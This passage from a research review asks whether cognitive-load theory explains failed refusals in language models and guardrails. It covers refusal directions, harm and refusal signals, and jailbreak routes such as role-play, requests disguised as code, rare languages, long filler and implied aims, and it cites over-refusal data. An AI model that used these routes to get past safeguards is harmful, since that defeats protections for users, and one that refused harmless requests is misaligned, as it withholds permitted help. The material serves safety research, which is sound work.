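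Selecting which text to attend to limits dilution but can leave out the item that matters. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared small models trained on contexts of about 8,000 tokens. Two designs select a fixed number of blocks of text, and both kept their attention about equally concentrated as the context grew. One found a planted item 99% of the time at 512,000 tokens. The other found it 25% of the time at 32,000 tokens and never at 512,000, because its selector stopped ranking the right block first.

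This result also weakens the case for using attention entropy to measure load, as *United Minds or Isolated Agents?* does. Entropy stayed nearly constant in both designs, even though one of them lost the item completely.

### How a transformer differs from a busy person

People under pressure skip things, as when a baggage screener never looks at the threat. A transformer, by contrast, computes a key and a value for every token in each layer, and softmax gives every token a weight above zero. A harmful sentence can have too little influence on the answer, but the model has still processed it. Designs like DeepSeek's are closer to the human case because a selector ranks the tokens, and attention may skip those ranked low.

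A transformer also stores its input differently from human working memory. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes attention as nearly lossless access to the past, because the keys and values of every position stay available. State-space models, another type of network, compress their input into a fixed-size summary and lose details. That summary is more like human working memory than a transformer's context window is.

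A language model does not tire across separate prompts, because its learned weights do not change during ordinary use. The vigilance decrement in humans therefore gives no reason to expect a model to miss more requests later in the day. Within one long conversation, earlier messages remain in the prompt and can dilute attention to later ones, but this effect comes from the prompt's length and disappears in a new conversation.

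A transformer also doesn't work under time pressure. It puts every token through the same number of layers regardless of prompt length, so a longer prompt gets more computation in total. A slower computer delays the answer but doesn't make it less accurate. The number of layers does limit how many steps the model can take before it writes the next token, and writing out its reasoning gives it more steps. But the written reasoning relies on the same attention. Bansal and colleagues show that a reasoning token's attention weight on a buried item limits how much information the token can carry from that item.

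In load theory, people cannot leave perceptual capacity unused, but an attention head can place surplus weight on a token called an attention sink, often the first in the prompt. In one example of about 4,000 tokens, *FocuSFT* (2026) found that only 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of the context, and that a different method of fine-tuning raised this to 41.4%. *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a change to the heads that cut the first token's share of attention from 47% to under 5%. Much of a model's attention can thus be idle even when the prompt is long, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long prompts use it all up.

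The transformer limit most like a fixed capacity is the size of the list of numbers that attention passes on, which is the same for short and long prompts. *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) proves that a list of d numbers cannot keep every possible pattern of attention distinct over more than d + 1 tokens. This limit matters most when a task needs details from many places at once, and noticing a single harmful sentence needs far fewer details.

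Confusion between similar items is another limit. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues calculate in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) that the lead an item needs depends on the number of confusable items, which may be much smaller than the number of tokens. In their fixed-length experiments, filler in the same format as the target reduced accuracy more than any other kind.

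A model can also fail on inputs longer than those it saw in training, which can look just like running out of capacity. In one test by Hu and colleagues, a model with full attention found a planted item 100% of the time at 8,000 tokens and never at 16,000. Adjusting how the model encoded positions and scaled its attention, without retraining, raised accuracy at 16,000 tokens to 99%. The model had failed because the positions were unfamiliar, not because it lacked capacity.

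### CogLoadBench: the same problem in a harder form

These mechanisms suggest that a model's burdens should differ from a person's. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, tested five open models on CogLoadBench, a set of problems whose presentation changes while the question and answer stay the same. Any fall in accuracy therefore comes from extraneous load and not from a harder problem.

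The problems were sums written in words, chains of facts such as "A becomes B, B becomes C", and analogies in which the model had to infer a rule from examples. Each test used 200 problems, and the prompt repeated the question at the end to indicate which one the model should answer. The table gives the average accuracy of the five models before and after each change.

| Change in presentation | Maths | Chains of facts | Analogies |
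|---|---|---|---|
| Remember three words | 88.3% → 88.5% | 97.2% → 95.9% | 45.0% → 38.5% |
| Count a common word | 88.3% → 82.2% | 97.2% → 94.8% | 45.0% → 40.8% |
| Do a multiplication as well | 88.3% → 85.1% | 97.2% → 94.3% | 45.0% → 38.6% |
| Add 49 other problems (19 for analogies) | 89.3% → 75.3% | 93.3% → 78.6% | 75.5% → 38.3% |
| Make the other problems more similar | 87.8% → 79.7% | 93.8% → 97.8% | 52.3% → 21.0% |
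| Scramble statements across problems | 89.5% → 55.1% | 97.9% → 83.7% | 49.7% → 18.5% |
| Imply one detail instead of stating it | 88.9% → 81.0% | 91.3% → 54.4% | 48.6% → 37.3% |

Asking the models to remember three words, a standard kind of working-memory load for people, hardly changed their average accuracy in maths, probably because the words stayed in the prompt, where attention could retrieve them at the end. Individual results varied more. Four of the models lost between 1 and 6 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 gained 14.5. Remembering words is unlikely to make sums easier, so the extra instruction may have changed how Llama laid out its answer. Three words are also a lighter load than the eight digits in the phishing experiments, and the same task did reduce accuracy on analogies.

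Scrambling did far more damage, lowering all five models' maths scores by between 25 and 40.5 points. Each statement carried a label giving its problem and its position within that problem, so the prompt still contained everything needed to solve it. Scrambling changes neither the length of the prompt nor the share of relevant text, so these can't explain the drop. The result shows that presentation matters at equal length, as a theory of extraneous load would predict. But models also see few interleaved word problems in training, so the drop doesn't establish that they ran out of capacity.

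Similar distractors hurt performance in the analogies, where they suggested a competing rule, but not in the chains of facts, where the names in the question identified the right chain. A distinctive name can give the target a much higher attention score than the distractors, even when the items are otherwise similar. A forecast based on similarity would therefore need to account for anything else that distinguishes the target.

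The effect of quantity also appeared in larger models and real documents. Gupta and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen models to find clauses in contracts. Going from one passage to fifty reduced their average score by 26.9 points, to 47.5 out of 100.

### A load score from inside the model

Gupta and colleagues also built a load score that can be computed without an answer from the model. They recorded 30 features of the model's internal activity as it processed a prompt, such as how strong the activations were and how much they changed between layers, but left out any direct measure of length. They then trained a small network on pairs of prompts to tell the harder presentation of a problem from the easier one.

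The load score was tested on new problems with the ranking measure, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both the load score and prompt length scored 1 at recognising prompts with added problems, which are always longer. On the other four kinds of load, the load score averaged 0.907 and prompt length 0.565. Making the problems themselves harder barely changed the load score, although it cut accuracy by 16.9 points on maths problems and 56.6 points on analogies.

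So a load score computed before the answer can outperform a token count, as a useful theory of load should. But this comparison tested whether the score could identify how the researchers had changed a prompt, which is easier than predicting whether the model will answer incorrectly. In a separate test, the researchers fitted the features to measured losses in accuracy, and the resulting score correctly ordered 86.8% of pairs of load settings. Those losses were averaged over many prompts, so the result is weaker evidence of which individual prompts will fail.

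The score's average also fell to 0.650 on kinds of load that were missing from its training, and it did no better than guessing on added tasks and implied details. Adding four example pairs of the new kind raised the average to 0.850. This suggests that the models have several distinct responses to difficult presentation rather than a single internal overloaded state. The researchers also tried to reduce the load directly by suppressing the activity that went with high load in two models, but scores on real documents rose by an average of only 0.42 points.

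CogLoadBench measured reasoning, not refusal. Its problems require several facts in the right order, so scrambling them greatly reduces performance. One plainly worded sentence can be enough to identify a harmful request, so a model that fails a scrambled arithmetic problem might still refuse that request.

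## How models refuse, and explanations that do not need overload

Researchers study how a model refuses by looking at its activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token in each layer. They have found that these activations can represent a request as harmful even when the model answers it. Their work also supports two explanations of failed refusals that do not require the model to run out of any capacity.

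### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of a model's activations that causes refusal. They studied 13 open chat models and followed the same three steps for each:

1. They gave the model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and recorded its activations at the formatting tokens between the instruction and the answer.
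2. At each layer and token position, they subtracted the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones.
3. They tried each difference on other instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best.

The model's refusal direction is the difference between its average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. The difference would be (4, 0), so only the first number would separate the two kinds of instruction. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and a direction can involve many of them.

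A difference between averages might be a by-product of refusal, so the researchers tested whether changing it changed the models' behaviour. First they removed the direction from every activation, which in the two-number example means setting the first number to zero. The models, which had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions, then answered many of them. Next the researchers added the direction to the activations for harmless instructions, and the models refused those too. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

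The direction does not fully explain refusal. When Arditi and colleagues removed it from Llama-2 7B by editing its weights, the model answered 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default system prompt.

### Several directions that work like one dial

Later studies found more than one such direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) adjusted a direction step by step until removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. They found families of directions that control refusal, including some that work independently of one another.

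Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 types of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening any one of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often.

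In signal detection terms, this looks like a lower criterion for refusing rather than better sensitivity. Joad and colleagues' test cannot give an ordinary d′, the standard measure of sensitivity, because they deliberately chose half of the harmful requests from those the model had answered and half of the harmless ones from those it had refused. Still, the test suggests that a prompt could weaken refusal just by reducing the model's overall tendency to refuse, without making harmful requests harder to tell from harmless ones.

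Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model produce the refusal signal in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*. They counted two components in each layer, the attention step and the step that then processes each token separately. In four open models, removing the refusal direction from the output of 28% to 48% of the components they considered had 88% to 101% of the full effect. Attention supplied most of the signal that separated harmful from harmless content. Filler could therefore weaken refusal by diluting attention, but tests on long prompts are needed to show how much it does so in practice.

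The refusal decision also passes through a narrow part of the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined the last token before the answer in four open models. The activations there varied along only about 8 to 15 independent dimensions, far fewer than at the tokens of the request. This could be the bottleneck that load theory requires, if the main task and the safety check had to share it. However, the directions for refusing and for making a moral judgement were nearly unrelated in two of the models, so the two decisions need not interfere with each other. The experiments did not test whether a demanding second task would reduce refusals.

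### Recognising harm without refusing

Arditi and colleagues compare harmful requests that models mostly refuse with harmless ones they mostly answer, so their method cannot separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying the model's mistakes. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which follows some formatting tokens.

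Harmful requests that the model answered resembled other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but by the end of the prompt they resembled harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model wrongly refused showed the reverse pattern. The model therefore seemed to encode harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt.

To test this, Zhao and colleagues took harmless instructions and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. When they strengthened the harm signal, the model changed its answer from no to yes. When they strengthened the refusal signal, it generally still answered no. Without the question, however, strengthening the refusal signal made the model refuse harmless instructions.

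Reblitz-Richardson repeated a version of this test with mixed results. Strengthening the harm signal reversed 33% of answers in one Qwen model. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reversed 23% in a first test but none in a stricter one that compared the harm direction with random directions of equal strength. The evidence that the harm signal causes the model's judgement is therefore weaker for Llama-3.1-8B than for the Qwen model.

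Zhao and colleagues also used this separation to build a detector that relies on the harm signal alone. It caught 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that had got past Qwen2's refusals, so Qwen2 already contained much of the information needed to catch them. Llama Guard 3, a separate guardrail, caught 17.8%.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the harm and refusal signals in successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. Prompts that gave the model a character to play left the harm signal high but lowered the refusal signal. Requests disguised as computer code lowered both. Reworded requests lowered the harm signal but raised the refusal signal, and the model still answered. This is evidence against any account in which the refusal signal alone decides the outcome. With the role-play and reworded requests, both signals became strong while the model was writing its answer,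 too late to stop it.

Chua and colleagues then trained the model so that the two signals would rise together. The average success rate across four types of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2%. Wrongful refusals fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on one set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, but rose from 7.4% to 8.1% on another. A more standard training method lowered attack success further, to 6.7%, but made the model refuse 48.8% of the harmless requests in the first set. Much of that method's apparent gain may therefore have come from a lower criterion for refusing.

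The new training helped much less with requests disguised as code, reducing attack success only from 35.0% to 29.0%. Chua and colleagues explain that these prompts produced almost no harm signal for the training to connect to refusal.

### Do people notice harm and fail to act?

Requests disguised as code resemble a weapon that a baggage screener fails to recognise as a threat, either by never looking at it or by mistaking it for something else. Role-play prompts are more like a weapon that the screener sees but lets through.

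People can fail in this second way too. A guard who spots a knife in his manager's bag may say nothing to avoid trouble. A clerk may notice a threat in a letter, decide to report it after finishing the pile, and then forget. Mental load does not explain the guard's silence, but it could explain the clerk's lapse, because other work displaced the intention to report.

The studies of email and baggage screening do not show how often people notice a threat and say nothing. They mostly recorded one judgement per item, so a person who did this would count as a miss, just like someone who never noticed the threat. Eye tracking can show whether screeners looked at a threat, but not whether they recognised it. Reminders helped people judge phishing emails, but this does not show that people had already noticed the warning signs, since those who forget to check for fraud may never notice them. In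 a closer human test, researchers would ask people who had let an item pass what they had noticed about it.

### Gaps in training and competing aims

In 2023, researchers who studied attacks on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude proposed two reasons why safety training fails. One is mismatched generalisation, or a gap in what safety training covered. The other is competing objectives, in which the model's training to follow instructions or continue text pushes it to answer while its safety training pushes it to refuse. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* still sorts attacks into these two groups.

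Competing objectives can be mistaken for load because both involve a conflict between the main task and safety. In load theory, the task leaves too little capacity for the safety check, but competing objectives can override a check that worked perfectly. Even a short, easy prompt could override the check if it gave the model a strong enough reason to comply.

Each explanation suggests a different pattern of internal signals when a model answers a harmful request.

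| Explanation | Harm signal at the end of the user's message | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| High perceptual load, or dilution | Weak | Weak as a result |
| Load that displaces the goal of checking | Could be strong | Weak |
| Competing objectives | Strong | Weak |
| Gap in safety training | Strong if the model understands the request | Weak |

The role-play prompts produced a strong harm signal but a weak refusal signal, which is therefore evidence against perceptual load and dilution. This result does not distinguish between the other explanations, although competing objectives fit well because the prompts give the model a reason to stay in character. Reblitz-Richardson found further signs of competition in GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Inserting arguments into this reasoning turned 6 of 10 refusals of harmful requests into answers,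 and 7 of 7 answers to harmless requests into refusals. These samples are small, but they show that the model's first assessment of a request did not always determine whether it refused.

Mismatched generalisation requires a model to understand more than its safety training covers. Reblitz-Richardson traced how this gap could arise in OLMo-3, whose developers released versions from many stages of training. The model's representation of right and wrong was almost complete before safety training began, but the refusal direction had only a weak precursor and formed mainly in the later training.

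To find out what refusal depends on, Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of OLMo-3's activations between the two requests in each of 42 pairs. The requests in each pair were similar but led to opposite moral judgements. Swapping more of the moral content reproduced up to 66% of the full effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about 24%, close to the effect of a single harm signal. OLMo-3's refusals thus seemed to depend on a narrow cue rather than on its wider representation of right and wrong. A request without that cue could get through even if the model represented why it was wrong.

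This result may not hold for other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, swapping the moral content affected refusal (85%) about as much as it affected moral judgement (79%). Even in OLMo-3, the gap between the two effects was uncertain because there were so few pairs.

If gaps in safety training cause failures, filling them should help. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that models became significantly safer after they were trained to refuse unsafe requests with attack wording added. One method that strongly protected Gemini 2.5 Flash often made models less helpful, so part of the improvement may again have come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

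### The same training can leave different gaps

The training data alone do not determine which prompts get through. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 small models. They started with 75 models that other researchers had trained, three on each of 25 collections of text. The three models trained on the same collection differed only in their random starting values and the order of the text. Chang, Kuo and colleagues then made two versions of each model, using the same safety training with the examples in a different order, and measured how often each version answered 3,212 disguised harmful requests.

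| What two models had in common | Correlation between their failure rates, prompt by prompt |
|---|---|
| The same initial training run and the same safety training | 0.984 |
| The same training text and safety training, but separate initial runs | 0.811 |
| The same safety training, but different text and separate initial runs | 0.779 |

Two models trained on the same text can thus have somewhat different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues compared 91 types of disguise, and the one that worked best against one model also worked best against a model from a separate training run on the same text in only 27% of comparisons. The training text mattered more for how often models failed overall, explaining about half of the variation in that rate.

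This limits what any theory can predict from the prompt alone. A load score and a measure of the prompt's distance from the safety-training data each stay the same whichever model receives the prompt. If failure rates from separate runs typically correlate at 0.811, a single ranking of prompts can correlate with them at no more than about 0.90 on average, the square root of 0.811. A theory could still predict well within that limit, but a perfect forecast would also need information about the particular model. The models in this study had only a billion parameters, and failure rates may correlate more or less closely among larger ones.

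### A short request in a rare language

Translating a short, simple harmful request into a language that is rare in the training data can help test whether refusals fail because of load or because of gaps in training. Translation may add tokens, but the request is still only a sentence or two, with no filler or second task. Translation should therefore make little difference if load is the main cause of failed refusals, but it should make refusal fail if the cause is a gap in training.

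*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) ran such a test on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. It divided the languages into four groups by how much training text is available. In the group with the most text, which includes English, Spanish and Chinese, Llama-3.1-8B answered about 8% of the requests. It answered 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B answered 75% in Yoruba, 90% in Scottish Gaelic and 96% in Swahili.

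Ifebi and colleagues also tested whether harmfulness could be detected in the models' activations. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length, and trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart from the activations. The classifier's ranking score was at least 0.85 in the three groups of languages with the most text, but fell close to 0.5, the level of chance, in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu.

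These scores suggest two kinds of failure. In languages such as Swahili and Turkish, the model contained information about harm but often did not produce a strong enough refusal signal. In the rarest languages, the model may not have detected the harm at all. Only the first is mismatched generalisation in the strict sense, because the second may come from poor language ability as well as a lack of safety training. The classifier could also have relied on particular words that the model did not use as signs of harm.

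The grouping has a similar weakness, because it reflects how much text exists in a language and not how much of the safety training used it. Hindi is in the same group as Swahili, but Llama answered only 15% of the harmful requests in Hindi. That could be because Llama's safety training included more Hindi than other languages in the group, but the study did not measure this.

A transformer puts every token through the same number of layers in any language, so an unfamiliar language does not require extra work from it as it does from a person reading slowly with a dictionary. This is a problem for supporters of load theory who might count an unfamiliar language as a load in itself. The model may represent the text less well, but that results from what it has learned rather than from extra work. If "load" includes any input that a model handles badly, it becomes another name for a gap in training.

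The exact percentages should be read with some caution because Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if it was confused or useless. This matters most in the rarest languages. One result is also hard to explain with any theory. In another version of the test, they converted the Scottish Gaelic and Yoruba requests to the Latin alphabet, which both languages already use. This should have changed little, but the share that Qwen answered fell to zero, from 90% and 75% respectively.

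The models also date from 2024 and are much smaller than today's leading systems, which may refuse more reliably in these languages. But even in small models, the difference between languages is far too large for a few extra tokens to explain. A load score based on length, added tasks or dense wording would rank one-sentence requests in Zulu among the least likely to get past refusals, but Llama answered 97% of them.

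## Do longer, busier or denser inputs get past refusals?

Load theory could be right that length, extra tasks and dense wording help some requests get past refusals, even though a one-sentence request in Zulu can get through without any load. The theory predicts that models miss more harmful requests as the amount of harmless text grows, and that filler similar to the request hides it better than neutral filler. It also predicts that adding a task increases misses even when the length stays the same, and that the errors are harmful requests let through rather than harmless ones refused. Most of the evidence is about length, and the clearest comes from guardrails, because researchers have tested them on harmful and harmless items wrapped in the same text.

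### Guardrails and long inputs

*LongGuard* tested 15 versions of 13 guardrails, with two guardrails run in both a strict and a loose setting. The researchers took short labelled items from 17 public safety datasets and placed each one in Wikipedia text, from which they had removed any passage that a guardrail marked unsafe. The finished inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words.

The share of unsafe items that the guardrails caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. Every version got worse, but WildGuard dropped from 86% to 0.1%, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard dropped from 84% to 69%. The share of harmless items that the guardrails correctly passed changed by only about one point on average.

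That small average combines opposite changes, since false alarms became rarer in 11 of the 15 versions as the inputs grew and more common in the other four. The increase was largely because these guardrails began to answer in the wrong format, which the researchers scored as an error. WildGuard did this on 40% of the longest inputs. Apart from these formatting failures, the errors were nearly all misses, as load theory predicts.

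We can calculate sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) from the two error rates. The table lists these values for four guardrails that almost always followed the format.

| Guardrail | Length in words | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 256 | 66.1% | 7.9% | 1.83 | 0.50 |
| | 32,768 | 14.5% | 1.8% | 1.05 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen (strict) | 256 | 87.9% | 15.3% | 2.19 | −0.07 |
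| | 32,768 | 33.5% | 4.8% | 1.24 | 1.05 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 256 | 83.0% | 10.6% | 2.20 | 0.15 |
| | 32,768 | 32.4% | 5.4% | 1.15 | 1.03 |
| PolyGuard | 256 | 91.9% | 32.8% | 1.84 | −0.48 |
| | 32,768 | 50.3% | 22.2% | 0.77 | 0.38 |

As inputs grew longer, all four models became worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones (lower sensitivity) and needed more evidence before flagging an item (a stricter criterion). For Llama Guard 3, the stricter criterion had the larger effect. On its own, it would have cut the share of harmful items flagged from 66% to 25%, while the loss of sensitivity alone would have cut it to 51%. A developer could lower the flagging threshold for long inputs, but this would not restore the lost sensitivity. To catch 66% of harmful items again at the greatest length, Llama Guard 3 would have to flag about 26% of harmless ones.

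A likely reason for the shift in the guardrail's criterion is that the harmless items include questions that merely sound dangerous. Filler that hides a harmful request would hide these too, so both correct and false alarms become rarer. Baggage screeners raise their criterion when targets are rare, but rarity cannot explain the shift here, because a guardrail judges each input separately and doesn't learn from recent ones.

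The fall in false alarms also suggests how the guardrails fail. A guardrail that judged each part of an input separately would raise more false alarms on longer inputs, unless it required stronger evidence before flagging a part. A guardrail that combined evidence from the whole input would raise fewer, because added harmless text would make both harmful and harmless inputs look more ordinary.

### What the filler does inside a guardrail

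In *LongGuard*'s control with repeated harmful text, detection fell by 18 points instead of 51, which suggests that dilution was the larger cause. Even the 18 points may overstate the effect of length, because an input that repeats one request hundreds of times is unlike anything in a guardrail's training.

The researchers then measured the total attention weight that the last token before the verdict gave to the unsafe text in six of the guardrails. From the shortest inputs to the longest, this share fell to between a third and a fifth of its original size in all six, while the filler's share grew. When the input consisted of repeated harmful text, the share that went to harmful text rose slightly.

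The model's score for answering "unsafe" also fell relative to its score for answering "safe", and in several guardrails the typical unsafe item ended up on the "safe" side. Guardrails and lengths with less attention on the unsafe text tended to have lower scores and fewer catches, even after the researchers adjusted for length. These are correlations, so the researchers also intervened directly, using inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 words:

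- **Hiding the filler.** When the guardrails could see only the unsafe text, they caught 70.2% of the items, up from 47.8%.
- **Hiding the unsafe text.** When the guardrails saw an equal amount of filler instead, they still answered "unsafe" 24.0% of the time. Some apparent catches in long inputs therefore probably did not depend on the unsafe text.
- **Boosting attention.** The researchers chose the 5% of attention heads that most consistently picked out unsafe text and multiplied the attention those heads gave it by eight. Detection rose by 6.4 points. The same change to randomly chosen heads had no benefit.

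The boost shows that attention to the harmful text affects the verdict. But it recovered less than a third as much as hiding the filler did, so diluted attention in those few heads cannot be the whole mechanism.

### The same model with different detectors

A Google DeepMind study separates dilution from capacity more cleanly, because it applied several detectors to one model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a larger model's activations, in this case those of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. The long ones had up to about a million, with a harmful request before, after or between large bodies of code.

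| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe with attention, trained on short inputs | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe with attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe that adds up the highest scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

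The averaging probe missed almost every long attack. This is a nearly pure case of dilution, because the probe has no memory to fill and no second task to do. The probe that adds up the highest scores makes the opposite error and flags long harmless inputs. A million tokens will usually include something harmless that looks suspicious, and the probe's threshold doesn't rise with length. This probe is an extreme example, and a version with fewer heads flagged only 7.8% of the harmless inputs.

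The two attention probes had the same design but different training. Training on long examples cut misses from 87.9% to 1.3% with hardly any more false alarms, so the improvement did not come just from a lower threshold for flagging inputs. Kramár and colleagues conclude that such probes have enough capacity for long inputs if they are trained on enough of them, although this made training 22 times as expensive.

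The probes all read Gemini's activations, and some found nearly every long attack, so Gemini had not lost the information that the request was harmful, even in a prompt of several hundred thousand words. When asked to judge the prompts, Gemini also did about as well on long ones as on short ones, though the long prompts used different harmful requests and small differences may mean little. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did much worse, missing 11.4% of the short attacks and 55.4% of the long ones.

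This means a detector can fail almost completely on long inputs even if it has no capacity limit, so a steep drop in performance as inputs get longer is weak evidence of overload. Other models or tasks may still have such a limit.

### Which filler hides harm best

*LongGuard* placed each unsafe item both in randomly chosen Wikipedia passages and in passages on a related topic, with the same length and position. At every length, the guardrails caught more of the items surrounded by related text, by 1.7 to 4.5 points on average. Only one of the 15 versions showed the reverse. If harmless text competed with a harmful request by resembling it, the related passages should have hidden the items better than the random ones.

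The researchers call this priming, and suggest that related text keeps the idea of risk active in the guardrail. But text about poisons or explosives might also make a guardrail more likely to label any input unsafe, which would lower the criterion without improving sensitivity. The comparison cannot separate these explanations because it covers only unsafe items. Either way, the second prediction fails for topic similarity. The share of harmful text cannot explain the difference, because it was the same in both versions.

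Similarity of form may matter more. In a smaller test with 800 items and six guardrails, *LongGuard* replaced the Wikipedia text with other kinds of filler. Between the shortest and longest inputs, detection fell from 69% to 27% with real chat conversations and from 84% to 49% with code. A user's request looks much more like a chat message than like code, so it could be harder to pick out from chat filler. But most of the 22-point gap at the greatest length was already present in inputs of about 250 words, so added length did not reduce detection much more with chat than with code.

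Position made a larger difference than topic. The guardrails caught harmful items less often in the middle of an input than at either end. For user prompts, this gap grew from 7 points at 256 words to 31 points at about 16,000. Two prompts with the same request and the same amount of filler can therefore differ greatly in how likely a guardrail is to catch them, but a forecast based only on length, share or mental load would rank them as equal.

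One remedy for dilution is to cut the input into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each separately and raise an alarm if any piece looks unsafe. *LongGuard* scored this method with F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms. On the longest inputs, using 256-word pieces raised the average score of six guardrails from 40 to 78. On the shortest inputs, cutting up the text slightly lowered the score.

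The gain from checking pieces separately fits dilution, but it does not rule out load, because a short piece also contains less to process. With piece size adjusted to input length, the average gain across five test sets was 22 points, but PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust, gained nothing. Checking pieces separately takes more computation, and it cannot catch a harmful aim that is apparent only when several pieces are read together.

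### Stated and implied requests

Guardrails only label text, and most of those in *LongGuard* have fewer than 15 billion parameters. The large models that answer users are much more consistent when the harmful request is stated plainly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 harmful requests in text from old books and gave them to 15 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They counted a response as unsafe only if an automated judge gave it the highest score for fulfilling the request.

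With no filler, all the responses were safe. With 16,000 tokens of book text, 96% were safe, and with 64,000 tokens (about 48,000 words), 95% were. Much of the decline came from Gemini 3 Flash, which fell to 55%, while the other 14 models averaged 97%. The first prediction therefore holds only weakly for these models.

The scoring may make the models look slightly better at refusing than they were, because a model that overlooked the request and wrote about the book would count as safe. The study thus shows that long filler rarely led to a harmful answer, but not that the models kept detecting harm.

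Far fewer responses were safe when the text implied the harmful aim but never stated it. On average, 55% were safe without filler and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. Having to infer the aim thus reduced safety far more than tens of thousands of words of filler did, much as implying one detail instead of stating it hurt the models' performance on CogLoadBench.

Fu and colleagues checked whether the models could still work out the puzzles by building harmless versions of them. The open model GPT-oss-20b worked out the aim in 95% to 100% of these at every length. Yet with the most demanding kind of inference and the longest filler, only 40% of its responses to the harmful versions were safe. It could evidently work out the aim, but did not reliably refuse when that aim was harmful. Since it solved nearly all the harmless versions, it can't have refused many of them, so its errors were mainly failures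 to refuse harmful ones.

The safe share fell most when the aim was implied rather than stated. Making the inference more complex lowered it only from 60% to 52% when there was no filler. Load theory could explain the large drop if working out the aim used capacity that the safety check needed, so that the check failed while the main task survived, as the argument from overload assumes. But safety training may simply have contained many stated requests and few implied ones, and the results fit that gap at least as well as they fit a capacity that gradually fills up.

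This is also not a clean test of the third prediction. An added task should leave the harmful request unchanged, but implying the aim removes the sentence that a model could have recognised. It is like spreading the parts of a weapon around a bag so that an airport screener sees nothing they have learned to recognise.

### Agents given padded tasks

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (*When Refusals Fail*, 2025) gave four agents harmful and harmless tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. They chose the easiest version of each task so that difficulty alone would not explain a failure with padding.

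Adding random tokens after the task changed refusal rates in different directions across models. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with the most padding. Grok 4 Fast refused about 80% without padding and fewer as the padding grew. The size of this drop is uncertain because the final rate is about 10% in the abstract but half the original rate, or about 40%, in the main text. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested.

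Load theory can fit the fall in Grok's refusals, but it can fit the rise in GPT-4.1-nano's only with a further assumption, such as that an overloaded model refuses when it cannot finish checking. Supporters would have to say in advance which models do this, because otherwise the theory would fit a fall, a rise or no change.

The agents also got worse at the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and its score on harmful ones fell to about a third. Grok's score on harmless tasks reached zero at 200,000 tokens. An agent in that state may refuse less and still be unable to carry out anything harmful. These results undermine the assumption that overload weakens the safety check before the main task, since GPT-4.1-nano got worse at the tasks while refusing more often.

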